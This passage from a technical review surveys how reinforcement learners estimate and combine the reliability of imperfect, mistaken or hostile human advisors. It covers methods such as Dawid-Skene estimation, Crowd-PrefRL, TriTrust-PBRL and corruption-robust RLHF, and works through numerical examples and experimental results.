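To avoid this, the learner has to recognise that the states are related, and the simplest way is to group them by type. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each advisor one reliability value per category of question, although it assumes these values are known. With four categories in place of 153 states, the learner needs 740 labels instead of 28,000. The saving depends on the categories matching the advisor's strengths. If a category mixes questions the advisor answers well with questions they answer badly, a single reliability value for that category has the same fault as a single overall accuracy, on a smaller scale.

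The learner can also try to find the groups itself. *Modeling Annotator Expertise*, an early model from supervised learning, estimates both the true labels and how each annotator's reliability varies with the input. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) learns each expert's quality as a function of the features of the situation. A decision tree can split situations into regions and ignore features that don't predict expertise. For the robot arm, one split on the distance to the nearest joint limit might separate most of the bad advice from the good. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues suggest extending REPaIR in a similar way, to generalize patterns of incorrect feedback to unseen states.

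Such methods can only find patterns in the features they are given, and the features that explain an advisor's mistakes may be irrelevant to the task. In the sorting experiment, the robot didn't need to know an object's colour to sort it by weight. But if heavy objects belonged in the blue box, a person who sorted by colour would be right about heavy blue objects and lightweight orange ones, and wrong about the rest. A robot that recorded both colour and weight could learn exactly when to follow that person, while one that recorded only weight could learn only that the person's advice about boxes was unreliable.

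## How should a learner combine several advisors of unknown quality?

When several advisors label the same moves, a learner can estimate each one's accuracy by comparing their answers, even before it has earned any reward. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may never be known. They used expectation-maximisation, the two-step procedure that Yamagata and colleagues later applied with Q-values. With several advisors, the procedure can start from the majority's answers instead of Q-values, and each round gives more weight to the advisors who seem accurate.

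A successor by Raykar and colleagues (2010) gives each annotator two accuracies, one for positive cases and one for negative cases. The two accuracies can describe a lenient advisor who approves most good moves but also many bad ones. The method trains a classifier at the same time, so the answers given for one case help to estimate the correct answer for similar cases.

### Measuring three advisors without an answer key

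Suppose three advisors with accuracies C₁, C₂ and C₃ answer the same right/wrong questions and make independent errors. Advisors 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is A₁₂ = C₁C₂ + (1 − C₁)(1 − C₂). This can be rewritten as:

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2C₁ − 1)(2C₂ − 1)

The three pairs of advisors give three such equations, which are enough to find the three accuracies:

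(2C₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If advisors 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 56% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. Then 2C₁ − 1 is 0.8, so C₁ = 0.9. The same calculation gives C₂ = 0.8 and C₃ = 0.6.

Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates, so either the designer must assume that the advisors are mostly better than chance, or the learner must use reward to choose between the two solutions. Even with that assumption, two advisors are not enough, because agreement of about 74% could come from accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 or from 0.85 for both.

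The estimates also need many shared questions if one advisor is weak. After 100 questions, the 56% figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the 0.12 in the formula could easily be 0.02 or 0.22. Advisors who rarely comment share fewer questions. If each labels 20% of actions, two advisors label the same step only 4% of the time, although the learner can also compare their labels from different visits to the same state.

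A learner that knows its advisors' accuracies should weight their votes accordingly. A simple majority vote among these three advisors is right 87.6% of the time, which is worse than following the best advisor alone. By Bayes' rule, the advisors' labels multiply the odds of the answers they support by 9, 4 and 1.5, so the best advisor outweighs the other two together (9 against 6). With one label from each advisor, this rule always chooses the best advisor's answer, but it also gives the odds that the answer is right. Those odds are 54 to 1 when all three agree and only 1.5 to 1 when the other two disagree with the best advisor, in which case even weak evidence from rewards should determine the choice.

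### Eight advisors in Pac-Man

Yamagata and colleagues extended Advise to several advisors by multiplying their feedback policies together. Using the shorter form of the Advise formula, the weight of action a is:

π_F(a) ∝ product over advisors n of (Cₙ/(1 − Cₙ))^Δₙ(s,a)

Cₙ is the learner's current estimate of advisor n's accuracy, and Δₙ is that advisor's net label count. As with a single advisor, a label from an advisor whose estimated accuracy is below 0.5 counts as evidence for the opposite label, and the learner multiplies the result by its own policy.

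They tested this on the 5 × 5 Pac-Man board with eight simulated advisors whose accuracies were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each advisor labelled 20% of actions. The learner found all eight accuracies and learned almost as fast as one that was given the true accuracies. It clearly outperformed both plain Q-learning and a learner that assumed Ĉ = 0.8 for every advisor.

A fixed Ĉ does worse because the average accuracy of these advisors is only 0.55, so a learner that assumes 0.8 gives a typical label about seven times the weight it should. Even a learner that assumed the correct average of 0.55 for everyone would waste most of the information in the labels. One label from each advisor would move its log-odds 0.16 towards the truth on average, compared with 4.3 if it knew each advisor's accuracy. About 31% of the information in the labels, counted one at a time, comes from the three advisors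 who are usually wrong.

This method, unlike Dawid and Skene's, checks each advisor separately against the learner's own policy, so two advisors can't directly raise each other's estimated accuracy by agreeing.

### Choosing which moves to ask about

With several advisors, each question takes several people's time. Erskine and colleagues therefore have the learner finish an episode, rank its moves by how uncertain it is about each, and ask the advisors only about the most uncertain ones.

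To rank a move, the learner first uses both labels and rewards to calculate the probability, p, that the move is the best in its state. For the rewards, it treats each Q-value as normally distributed, with a standard deviation that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits.

The usual measure of uncertainty for a yes/no question, Shannon entropy, is highest at p = 0.5. With four possible moves, however, a learner that knows nothing gives each move a probability of 0.25. Erskine and colleagues therefore rescale p before calculating the entropy, where N is the number of actions:

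p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1))

When N = 4, p = 0.25 becomes 0.5, which gives the maximum uncertainty of 1 bit. The uncertainty falls to 0.81 bits at p = 0.5 and 0.22 bits at p = 0.9.

They also changed how the learner estimates accuracy. It pools all the advisors' labels with its own policy to judge which moves are best, then credits each advisor with the expected number of correct labels. This is closer to Dawid and Skene's approach, because each advisor's labels help the learner judge the other advisors. Every advisor starts with an imaginary record of 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones. Even if the learner could judge every label perfectly, an advisor with C = 0.3 would need to give about 200 labels before its estimated accuracy fell to 0.5.

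The game tests used four simulated advisors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The games were Pac-Man, Taxi (a cab collects and delivers a passenger) and Frozen Lake (the learner must cross a grid without falling into holes). Each result averages 50 runs of 1,000 episodes. Another test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept in place of some preclinical trials. The learner chose insulin doses for three virtual patients, and five advisors with accuracies from 0.3 to 0.9 labelled its choices. The correct labels came from an existing dosing program.

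The table shows the area under the learning curve for the games, where a larger area means faster learning. For the patients, it shows the percentage of time during training that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range.

| Task | No advice | Random questions | Most uncertain moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, many routes | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
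| Frozen Lake, maze | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Glucose, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Glucose, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Glucose, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the gain came from having advice at all. Choosing the questions carefully made little difference in Taxi but improved the result by 38% in the Frozen Lake maze. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when many routes work, a learner may be unsure which of several acceptable moves to make, and asking about them helps little. In the maze, a few moves decide whether the learner can reach the goal.

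In a separate Pac-Man test with one advisor, having to estimate accuracy slightly reduced the learner's performance. The learner did best when the advisor had C = 0.8 and the learner already knew this value.

### Judging the proposal instead of the advisor

A learner can judge each proposed action by its estimated value, without keeping a record for each advisor. In *AC-Teach*, Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues (2019) trained robots using several "teachers", simple programs that each handled part of a task. In one task, one teacher could pick up a cube and another could put it down in the right place. At each step, the learner and every teacher propose an action. A neural network called the critic, which learns from environment reward, estimates the value of each proposal, and the learner considers the one with the highest estimate. Thompson sampling ensures that uncertain proposals still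 get tried.

Because the critic evaluates actions, the learner can use a teacher who is excellent in one state and useless in the next without estimating the teacher's accuracy separately for each state. But good teachers can still interfere with each other. If one moves the robot towards the left corner and another towards the right, alternating between them keeps it from reaching either. The learner therefore follows the same teacher until the critic's estimates favour switching with enough confidence. The longer it has followed that teacher, the less confidence it needs to switch.

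In the cube task, Kurenkov and colleagues' method learned faster and reached a higher final score than the alternatives they tried. When they removed the placing teacher and left only a noisy picking teacher, the other methods failed to learn, while theirs approached the performance of a noisy teacher that could do the whole task. They also restored both teachers and added one, two or four teachers that proposed random actions. Their method did worse with each addition but still outperformed the alternatives.

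The method keeps no record of each advisor's performance, which probably contributed to that decline. Even after a teacher has made thousands of bad proposals, the method can't infer that the next one will probably be bad too. It has to judge each proposal on its own merits, which is hardest at the start, when the critic is untrained. With two useful teachers, four random ones and the learner's own proposal, an untrained critic that chose at random would pick a useful teacher 29% of the time.

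*Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2018) combines advisors who estimate how good each state is. The learner uses a weighted average of these estimates as a potential for reward shaping, which adds to the reward without changing the optimal policy. After each episode, it gives more weight to the advisors whose estimates were closer to the returns it observed.

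Suppose two experts start with equal weight, one predicts a return of 10 and the other 0, and the learner observes 10. If returns have a standard deviation of 5 and the learner has a uniform prior over the weights, the first expert's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.63. If the learner instead assumed that exactly one expert was right, the weight would rise to 0.88. The slower update allows the learner to settle on a mixture if a combination of experts predicts better than any single one.

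Early returns can mislead this method because they reflect the learner's poor play at that stage. An expert who correctly predicts the returns from good play may at first look worse than one who predicts low returns. The potential-based form keeps these errors from changing the final policy, but they can still slow learning. Gimelfarb and colleagues report faster learning in a grid world and on cart pole. The page for their public code, *bayesian reward shaping*, lists a later fix for a critical error in how the code updated the experts' weights, so the published learning curves may not match the corrected code's results.

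### Weighing a crowd's preferences

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses agreement among advisors to train robots from preferences, with no environment reward. Every member of a simulated crowd compares the same pairs of short behaviours. The learner calculates the covariance between each two members' answers and arranges the results in a matrix. If errors are independent, each entry off the diagonal is proportional to (2Cᵢ − 1)(2Cⱼ − 1), the same product as in the three-advisor example. The matrix's leading eigenvector gives each member a weight roughly proportional to 2C − 1, and the learner takes the answer with the larger total weight.

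These weights differ slightly from those given by Bayes' rule. For accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the ideal weights would be in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.2, so the best advisor would tie with the other two combined instead of outweighing them. But the method is quick to calculate and has no settings to tune.

Chhan and colleagues generated 100 random crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 members), with most members having error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90% of crowds, and it beat the best individual member in nearly all of them. The improvement over the majority vote was usually less than 4 percentage points and was largest when members differed most in accuracy.

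They then trained three simulated robots with a crowd of 15 where the weighted vote was about 4 points more accurate than the majority vote. All three robots earned more reward with the weighted vote, and two came close to the results with perfect labels. With another crowd of 15, where the two votes were about equally accurate, the differences were smaller. Each average covers only the middle six of ten runs, so it doesn't show how often either method failed badly.

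The weights can also show when some members have a different goal. When 11 of 15 members preferred a hopping robot to move forward and the other four preferred it to jump high, the weights of the two groups fell on opposite sides of zero. After more training, the robot's behaviours tended to be good or bad for both goals, so the groups stopped disagreeing and the weights no longer separated them.

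### How much more advisors can help

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculated how much a learner can gain from more advisors when the advisors may be biased. In each episode, M advisors compare the learner's attempt with one by a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's attempt with probability p*, while advisor m prefers it with probability pₘ. The *imperfection budget*, ω, is an upper limit on each advisor's total deviation over K episodes:

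sum over episodes of |pₘ − p*| ≤ ω

Random variation in individual answers doesn't count towards ω as long as the probabilities are right. A persistent taste for the wrong behaviour does.

Regret here is the learner's total shortfall, compared with the best policy, in how often the ideal judge would prefer its attempts to the reference. If the learner already knows how its actions affect the environment, Shi and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order √(K/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms and factors for the complexity of the task. They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms. The table shows the sum of the terms for 10,000 episodes, without the constant factors.

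| Advisors, M | No deviation | 0.001 per episode | 0.01 per episode | 0.1 per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 150 | 1,050 |
| 25 | 20 | 30 | 120 | 1,020 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 110 | 1,010 |

Adding advisors reduces the first term but not the second. Going from one advisor to 100 cuts regret by 90% if they are unbiased, but only by about 8% if each deviates by 0.1 per episode. If the deviation per episode never shrinks, the total deviation ω grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, and no algorithm can guarantee that the learner's average shortfall will approach zero.

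The proof of the second term considers a case where one of two actions is slightly better, but every advisor answers as if they were equal. Each label is then equally likely to pick either action, regardless of which is better, so adding more advisors doesn't help the learner identify the better one.

Simply pooling the answers can be much worse than the table suggests. Shi and colleagues show that treating every label as unbiased, as a standard method does, can lead to regret of order ω√K. Again ignoring constants, that is 1,000 when ω = 10 and K = 10,000, compared with 30 for their algorithm with 25 advisors. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where plausible explanations of the data still differ widely, since a biased label could do the most damage there. It needs an upper bound on ω in advance, and the guarantee fails if the true value is higher.

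If the learner must also discover how its actions affect the environment, a further term grows with √K and does not shrink as the number of advisors, M, increases. Extra advisors give the learner more opinions on each attempt, but they don't add to its experience of the environment because they all judge the same attempt.

### When advisors share a misconception

A learner can infer advisors' accuracy from their agreement only if their errors are independent. Suppose advisors 1 and 2 learned the game from the same bad guide, so they always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time. Advisor 3 is right 90% of the time, independently of them, and agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The three-advisor formula then estimates the first two advisors' accuracy at 100% and the third's at 58%, and more labels would only make the learner more confident in these estimates.

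Partly shared errors also distort the estimates. Suppose 15 advisors share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 20% of moves. On the other 80%, each is right 87.5% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each advisor's true accuracy is 0.7, but any two agree 82.5% of the time, so the formula would give an accuracy of 0.90. If all their errors were independent, a majority of 15 advisors with C = 0.7 would be right 95% of the time. Here the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more advisors can't raise that figure.

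Most advisors in a group could plausibly share a misconception. In Scherf and colleagues' sorting task, many people assumed that the robot should sort by colour, and asking more of them would have produced more agreement on the wrong boxes. None of the multi-advisor experiments here tested a misconception shared by most of the group. Yamagata and colleagues and Erskine and colleagues used simulated advisors that erred at random, while Chhan and colleagues assumed that the majority had the right goal. If the 11 people who wanted the hopping robot to move forward had been wrong, the learner would have assigned the same weights and still treated the other four as outliers.

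How well environment reward exposes a misconception that advisors share depends on how the learner uses the reward. In Kurenkov and colleagues' method, the number of teachers proposing an action does not affect the value the critic gives it. Yamagata and colleagues' method checks each advisor against rewards alone, so a shared mistake lowers every advisor's estimated accuracy once the Q-values are good enough to reveal it.

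Erskine and colleagues' method is more vulnerable to wrong labels, because the pooled labels help decide which labels were correct. At the start, four labels favouring an action, one from each advisor, multiply its odds by several thousand. Under the exploration rule used in the games, this outweighs a Q-value gap of about 13 points. If all four labels are wrong and the gap is smaller than that, the learner counts them as correct and gives all four advisors more weight next time.

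As with a single advisor, shared advice can keep the learner from finding evidence against it, and a group's combined labels make this more likely. Suppose 15 advisors with an estimated accuracy of 0.7 each label a shortcut "wrong" once. Together, these labels imply odds of about 330,000 to 1 against the shortcut. If the longer route leads to failure, its Q-value will soon fall far enough for the learner to try the shortcut. If the longer route also succeeds, but more slowly, the rewards give no sign of a problem, and the learner may never take the shortcut. Rewards are therefore better at correcting shared advice that leads to failure than shared advice that is merely second best.

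A designer can look for shared mistakes by estimating each advisor's accuracy both from its agreement with the other advisors and from reward. If the advisors agree much more than their reward-based accuracies would predict, their errors are probably not independent, or the reward function is wrong. Making the learner try some moves that all the advisors reject would help distinguish these cases, at least in tasks where one bad move does little harm.

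## Can a learner tell a mistaken advisor from a hostile one?

A learner usually can't tell a mistaken advisor from a hostile one by their labels alone. Suppose a Pac-Man volunteer mixes up the two keys and presses "b" for every good move and "c" for every bad one. Someone who wanted Pac-Man to lose would press the same keys. Both advisors have an accuracy of zero, and any calculation based on their labels gives the same result for both.

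A learner can tell different patterns of error apart. An advisor who guesses is right about half the time, and one who makes occasional mistakes is right more often, so an accuracy clearly below 0.5 has a systematic cause. A learner that can check the labels can detect this from few of them, since a guesser gets five or fewer of 20 labels right only about 2% of the time.

An advisor who is right about minor decisions and wrong about important ones can still have high overall accuracy if most decisions are minor. The table gives an innocent and a hostile cause for each pattern.

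| Pattern in the labels | Innocent cause | Hostile cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy near chance | The advisor doesn't understand the task | The advisor wants to waste the learner's time |
| Accuracy well below chance | The advisor has swapped two buttons | The advisor wants the learner to fail |
| Right on minor decisions, wrong on important ones | The advisor has never seen a rare emergency | The advisor wants to be trusted when it matters |

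Some methods for detecting adversaries define an adversary only by the data an annotator provides. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) assumes that honest annotators are better than random and make independent errors, and that adversaries can depart from this model in any way. Honest people who share a misconception also depart from the model, so such a method could flag the people who told a robot to sort by colour.

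The advisor's motive matters mainly because it affects what the advisor does next. Explaining the keys again should fix the labels from a volunteer who mixed them up, but not those from a saboteur. A hostile advisor might also notice that the learner is reversing the labels and start behaving differently, which a confused one has no reason to do. A designer can test the advisor with questions whose answers are known, but these have to look as important as the real ones, because an advisor who gives wrong answers only to important questions would pass otherwise.

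### A trust value that can be negative

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* presents an algorithm, TriTrust-PBRL, that handles helpful, random and opposed advisors with a single number for each. It learns from preferences between short clips of behaviour, with no environment reward. A neural network predicts a reward for each step, and R is the total over a clip. If ΔR is clip A's total minus clip B's, the probability that advisor k prefers A is:

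P(k prefers A) = σ(α_k × ΔR), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here α_k is the learner's trust in advisor k. The formula is the β model of human choice, except that α_k can be negative. When ΔR = 2, a trust of 1 gives a probability of 88%, a trust of 0 gives 50%, and a trust of −1 gives 12%.

The learner adjusts the rewards and the trust values together, so as to make the observed answers more probable. For a single answer, the gradient of the loss with respect to trust is:

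[σ(α_k × ΔR) − y] × ΔR

where y is 1 if the advisor chose A and 0 if the advisor chose B. Training moves trust in the opposite direction to the gradient.

Suppose ΔR = 2 and trust is 0.5, so the learner expects the advisor to choose A 73% of the time. If the advisor chooses A, the gradient is −0.54 and trust rises. If the advisor chooses B, the gradient is 1.46 and trust falls. An advisor who chooses A 90% of the time therefore raises trust on average, while one who chooses at random gives an average gradient of 0.46 and lowers it. When trust is −0.5, random choices give an average gradient of −0.46 and raise it, so they always push trust back towards zero. An advisor who chooses A only 20% of the time pushes trust below zero until it reaches −0.69, where the learner also expects A 20% of the time.

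Negative trust reverses the effect of an advisor's answers. The trust α_k is a factor in the reward gradient, so when it is negative, a vote for B raises A's reward relative to B's. Advise also reverses labels when C is below 0.5, while REPaIR decides separately for each label. The advisors all share one reward network, so they don't need to judge the same clips, whereas the members of Chhan and colleagues' crowd did.

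### Two explanations that fit equally well

The model depends only on the product of each advisor's trust value, α_k, and ΔR. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves each product unchanged, since (−α_k) × (−ΔR) = α_k × ΔR. Any set of answers therefore has two explanations that fit equally well but imply opposite behaviour. The learner can't tell which is right by collecting more answers, just as it can't by collecting more labels from a single advisor.

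Suppose A is the better clip. Two honest advisors each choose A in eight comparisons out of ten, and one hostile advisor chooses A in two out of ten.

| Explanation | R(A) − R(B) | Trust in the honest advisors | Trust in the hostile advisor | Predicted choices of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | +1.39 | +1, +1 | −1 | 80%, 80%, 20% |
| B is better | −1.39 | −1, −1 | +1 | 80%, 80%, 20% |

TriTrust-PBRL's starting values determine which of them it chooses. It starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every advisor, so its first adjustments give every vote equal weight. A has 18 of the 30 votes, which pulls R(A) − R(B) towards 0.41. The learner's ranking now agrees with the honest advisors but not the hostile one, so their trust values separate. Once the hostile advisor's trust becomes negative, its eight votes for B count for A. A then has 24 of the 30 votes, and the difference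 in reward grows to 1.39.

If two of the three advisors are hostile, A gets only 12 of the 30 votes. The difference in reward starts negative, and the same process leads the learner to trust the two hostile advisors and reverse the honest one's answers. It becomes just as confident that B is better, and its predictions fit the answers as well as before. The paper calls the requirement that honest advisors outnumber hostile ones the *reliable-majority condition*.

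An honest majority may not be enough. If the two honest advisors are right only 60% of the time and the hostile one is wrong 90% of the time, A gets 13 of 30 votes, and the learner starts in the wrong direction. The initial vote depends on the sum of 2C − 1 over the advisors, which is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4 here. The paper's experiments included weaker hostile advisors but not weaker honest ones.

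Other crowdsourcing methods have a similar limit. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) tested an algorithm on 17 public datasets and found that it could cope with around half the workers being corrupted. The one exception was a dataset whose ordinary workers seemed unreliable.

A small amount of outside evidence can settle which explanation is right. If the learner gives both explanations equal odds, and someone known to be right 95% of the time compares A with B once, the odds become 19 to 1 in favour of the explanation that matches their answer. In a real task, the learned reward may also rank some pairs wrongly, so it is safer to check several. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) analyses learning from a dataset in which most of the data may be false. A learner can produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the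 truth, and can then use a small amount of verified data to choose among them.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, calculated how many items a manager must rate to select good ones using workers' ratings, when only some workers are reliable and the rest can behave in any way. If half the items are good and the manager tolerates 10% bad ones in the selection, their formula gives about 200 ratings by the manager, ignoring constants and logarithms. This number stays the same however many workers there are and however many are reliable. The number of ratings needed from each worker does depend on the fraction who are reliable, and when that is 40%, the same formula gives about 310,000. The result shows that a little checking can in principle replace an honest majority, but requiring so many ratings from each worker is impractical.

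### Results with hostile experts

The *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* experiments first tested the reward and trust learning alone, on artificial clips with known rewards. They covered every possible mixture of reliable, random and opposed experts in a group of ten. The learner found the correct orientation of the reward in about 99% of runs where reliable experts outnumbered opposed ones, and in about half of runs where the two were equal in number. When opposed experts outnumbered reliable ones, the learner settled on the reversed reward.

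The starting point affected the results as much as the experts did. The table shows how often the learner found the correct orientation in 200 runs with four experts.

| Experts | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 opposed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 opposed | 0% | 62.5% |

If the initial rewards are large, the learner has strong preferences before it receives any answers, and it then trusts whichever experts happen to agree with those preferences. With smaller random rewards, of the size a neural network typically starts with, it still found the correct orientation in at least 92% of runs whenever reliable experts outnumbered opposed ones.

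The robot tests used four simulated experts, three reliable and one who tended to prefer the worse clip. They compared TriTrust-PBRL with PEBBLE, which weights all answers equally, and with two methods built to resist wrong labels. RIME filters out suspicious comparisons, and MCP mixes comparisons to dilute the effect of wrong ones. Each result is an average of ten runs.

- In Sweep-Into, where a robot arm pushes an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a learner given the true reward. RIME reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero.
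- In Door-Open, TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply.
- In Cheetah-Run, where a simulated animal has to run fast, TriTrust-PBRL earned about 800 points. The best of the others, RIME, earned at most 570.

When the fourth expert answered at random instead, the differences were much smaller. This supports the idea that the gains came from reversal and not just better filtering. RIME and MCP look for bad comparisons without using the expert's identity, so they weren't designed to handle a consistently opposed expert.

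The fourth task, Walker-Walk, did not include RIME or MCP. It varied the mixture of five experts and the number of comparisons. With two reliable and three random experts, the learner earned 263 points after 500 comparisons. Replacing one random expert with an opposed one raised this to 533, since the opposed expert's answers contained information the learner could use. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. It also appeared in only three of the four pairs of mixtures that tested this replacement, and each score is an average over five runs.

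In a further test on Walker-Walk, with two reliable experts, two random ones and one opposed, the algorithm needed more than negative trust values to perform well. The full version also shrinks the influence of experts whose trust is near zero, and it reached about 950 points. Without this step, it stalled at about 550, because the two random experts still had too much influence while their trust was falling.

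The algorithm assumes that one trust value describes each expert everywhere. In the artificial tests, one expert reversed a random quarter of its answers and was reliable otherwise. Its trust value settled slightly above zero, which is reasonable for an expert that is mostly right. The result could be much worse if the expert reversed its answers on the comparisons that mattered most.

### Advisors who are wrong when it matters

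Love and colleagues mention a malicious expert who gives correct advice in low-reward states and incorrect advice in high-reward ones. CLUE assumes that an expert is equally accurate in every state, so it cannot model this one.

Suppose a learner faces 100 decisions with two options each. A wrong choice loses 1 point in 90 of them and 100 points in the other 10. An advisor who is right about the 90 and wrong about the 10 is 90% accurate, but a learner who follows this advice loses 1,000 points. The learner would lose 545 points on average by tossing a coin, and 109 by following an advisor who was right 90% of the time in both groups.

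Accuracy does not reveal the problem because it counts every decision equally. If the learner weights each decision by the points a mistake would lose, the first advisor's score is 90/1,090, or 8%. A learner that used this score for every decision would reverse all the advice, losing 90 points on the minor decisions but getting all the important ones right. Separate estimates for minor and important decisions would work better, because the learner could follow the advice on the minor ones and reverse it on the important ones.

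However, weighting mistakes by lost reward makes the estimate less precise, because the ten important decisions determine almost the whole score. 100 labels then give about as much precision as 12 equally weighted ones. The learner also has to know how much reward a mistake would lose. It can estimate this from the gap between its Q-values, but these are poor early in learning, and a state may look unimportant only because the learner has never seen what can go wrong there. The designer may have to specify in advance which decisions are important. Hedge and EXP4 already account for the size of a mistake because they score advisors by losses instead of counting errors, but they react slowly.

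TriTrust-PBRL also gives more weight to errors on comparisons with a large reward difference, because its trust gradient has ΔR as a factor. Suppose an advisor is right in nine comparisons where ΔR is 0.1 and wrong in one where it is 5. Starting from a trust of zero, the nine correct answers give a total gradient of −0.45 and the wrong one gives +2.5, so trust becomes negative despite an accuracy of 90%. This works only if the reward network already predicts a large ΔR for the tenth comparison. The paper didn't test such an advisor.

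Errors on the most important comparisons can do severe damage. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) simulated annotators who were wrong about the pairs with the largest differences in true reward. On HalfCheetah, a running task, a standard learner earned 94% of what it could with the true reward when about 6% of the answers were wrong, 84% when 12.5% were wrong, and only 9% when 25% were wrong. In a separate test, where errors fell mainly on close comparisons, the learner earned 79% at the highest noise level. The tests weren't matched for number of errors, so they can't isolate the effect of where the errors fall, but they show that 75% accurate feedback can be almost useless.

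A long record of good advice is consistent with both honesty and a plan to exploit the learner's trust later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an advisor with unknown motives. The advisor benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate information, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

Estimates of accuracy change too slowly to prevent this. After 200 correct suggestions, one disastrous suggestion lowers CLUE's estimate only from 0.995 to 0.990, or by about 0.05 in the later version with a forgetting factor of 0.05. In both versions the estimate drops only after the harm is done, but a designer can limit that harm by not letting any decision depend too heavily on one advisor, however good that advisor's record.

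### Limiting the damage without identifying the advisor

TriTrust-PBRL could cope with one hostile expert in four because each answer was linked to the expert who gave it and each expert behaved the same way throughout. *Corruption-robust* methods require neither condition. They assume a limit on how much of the feedback is false, and their guarantees hold no matter which answers are false.

Bukharin and colleagues give each comparison an extra number, δ, that can explain away a surprising answer. Their algorithm, R3M, models the probability of the observed choice as σ(ΔR + δ), where ΔR is now the reward of the chosen clip minus that of the rejected one. A penalty of λ × |δ| stops the learner from explaining away everything. The best δ for each comparison is:

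δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − ΔR, 0)

This caps the pull of any single answer on the reward at λ. In ordinary training, an answer that contradicts the learner by 3 reward units has a pull of 0.95, and an answer on which the learner is undecided has a pull of 0.5. Setting λ = 0.2 reduces both to 0.2.

R3M's error is guaranteed to approach zero as data accumulate only if false answers make up a shrinking share of the total. For example, they could be 1% of 10,000 comparisons and 0.1% of a million. If the share stays at 5%, the guaranteed limit on the error levels off above zero. When false answers are rare enough, the guaranteed accuracy is of the same order as with clean data.

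When 25% of answers were wrong, R3M raised the reward on HalfCheetah from 9% to 21% of the level achieved with the true reward, on a four-legged robot from 21% to 26%, and on a hopping robot from 8% to 16%. All three robots still performed badly. An error rate of 25% is far above what the theory covers.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows a fixed share, ε, of the comparisons to be false in any way. When the data cover all relevant behaviour well, its algorithm repeatedly fits a reward model and keeps the share 1 − ε of comparisons that fit it best. The resulting policy's shortfall from the best policy is roughly proportional to ε. With less complete coverage, the shortfall grows as √ε or ε^(1/4), depending on what the data include. For ε = 1%, the three rates give 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before factors for the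 length and complexity of the task. More data of the same quality would not remove the shortfall.

False feedback costs more when the aim is to avoid rare disasters. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, judge a policy by its average return in the worst share, p, of episodes. After each of K episodes, the learner receives one comparison between its attempt and a fixed reference, and at most F of these answers are false. If the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, its regret is of order:

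(d/κ) × [√(K/p) + F/p]

Here d is the number of features that describe an attempt, and κ reflects how strongly the answers depend on reward. The first term is the loss from learning from honest but noisy answers, and the second is the loss from false ones. If p = 0.2, each false answer causes five times as much loss as it would if the learner were maximizing only its average return, because the answer may concern the bad episodes that determine the score.

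For 6,000 episodes and p = 0.2, the two terms are equal at about 35 false answers, or 0.6% of the total, ignoring constants and logarithms. Above that number, the corruption term is larger. The designer must supply an upper limit on F, and the regret bound depends on that limit even if every answer is honest.

Like the one from Shi and colleagues, the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve unfamiliar behaviour, and it sets the weight before receiving the answer. In a small test problem with 20 false answers in 6,000 episodes, this weighting reduced average regret from 5,367–5,505 to 2,603–2,700 across four patterns of false answers. A learner that ignored possible corruption sometimes had lower regret still, because it was less cautious. But with 80 false answers, that learner's range of plausible rewards excluded the true one in all ten runs.

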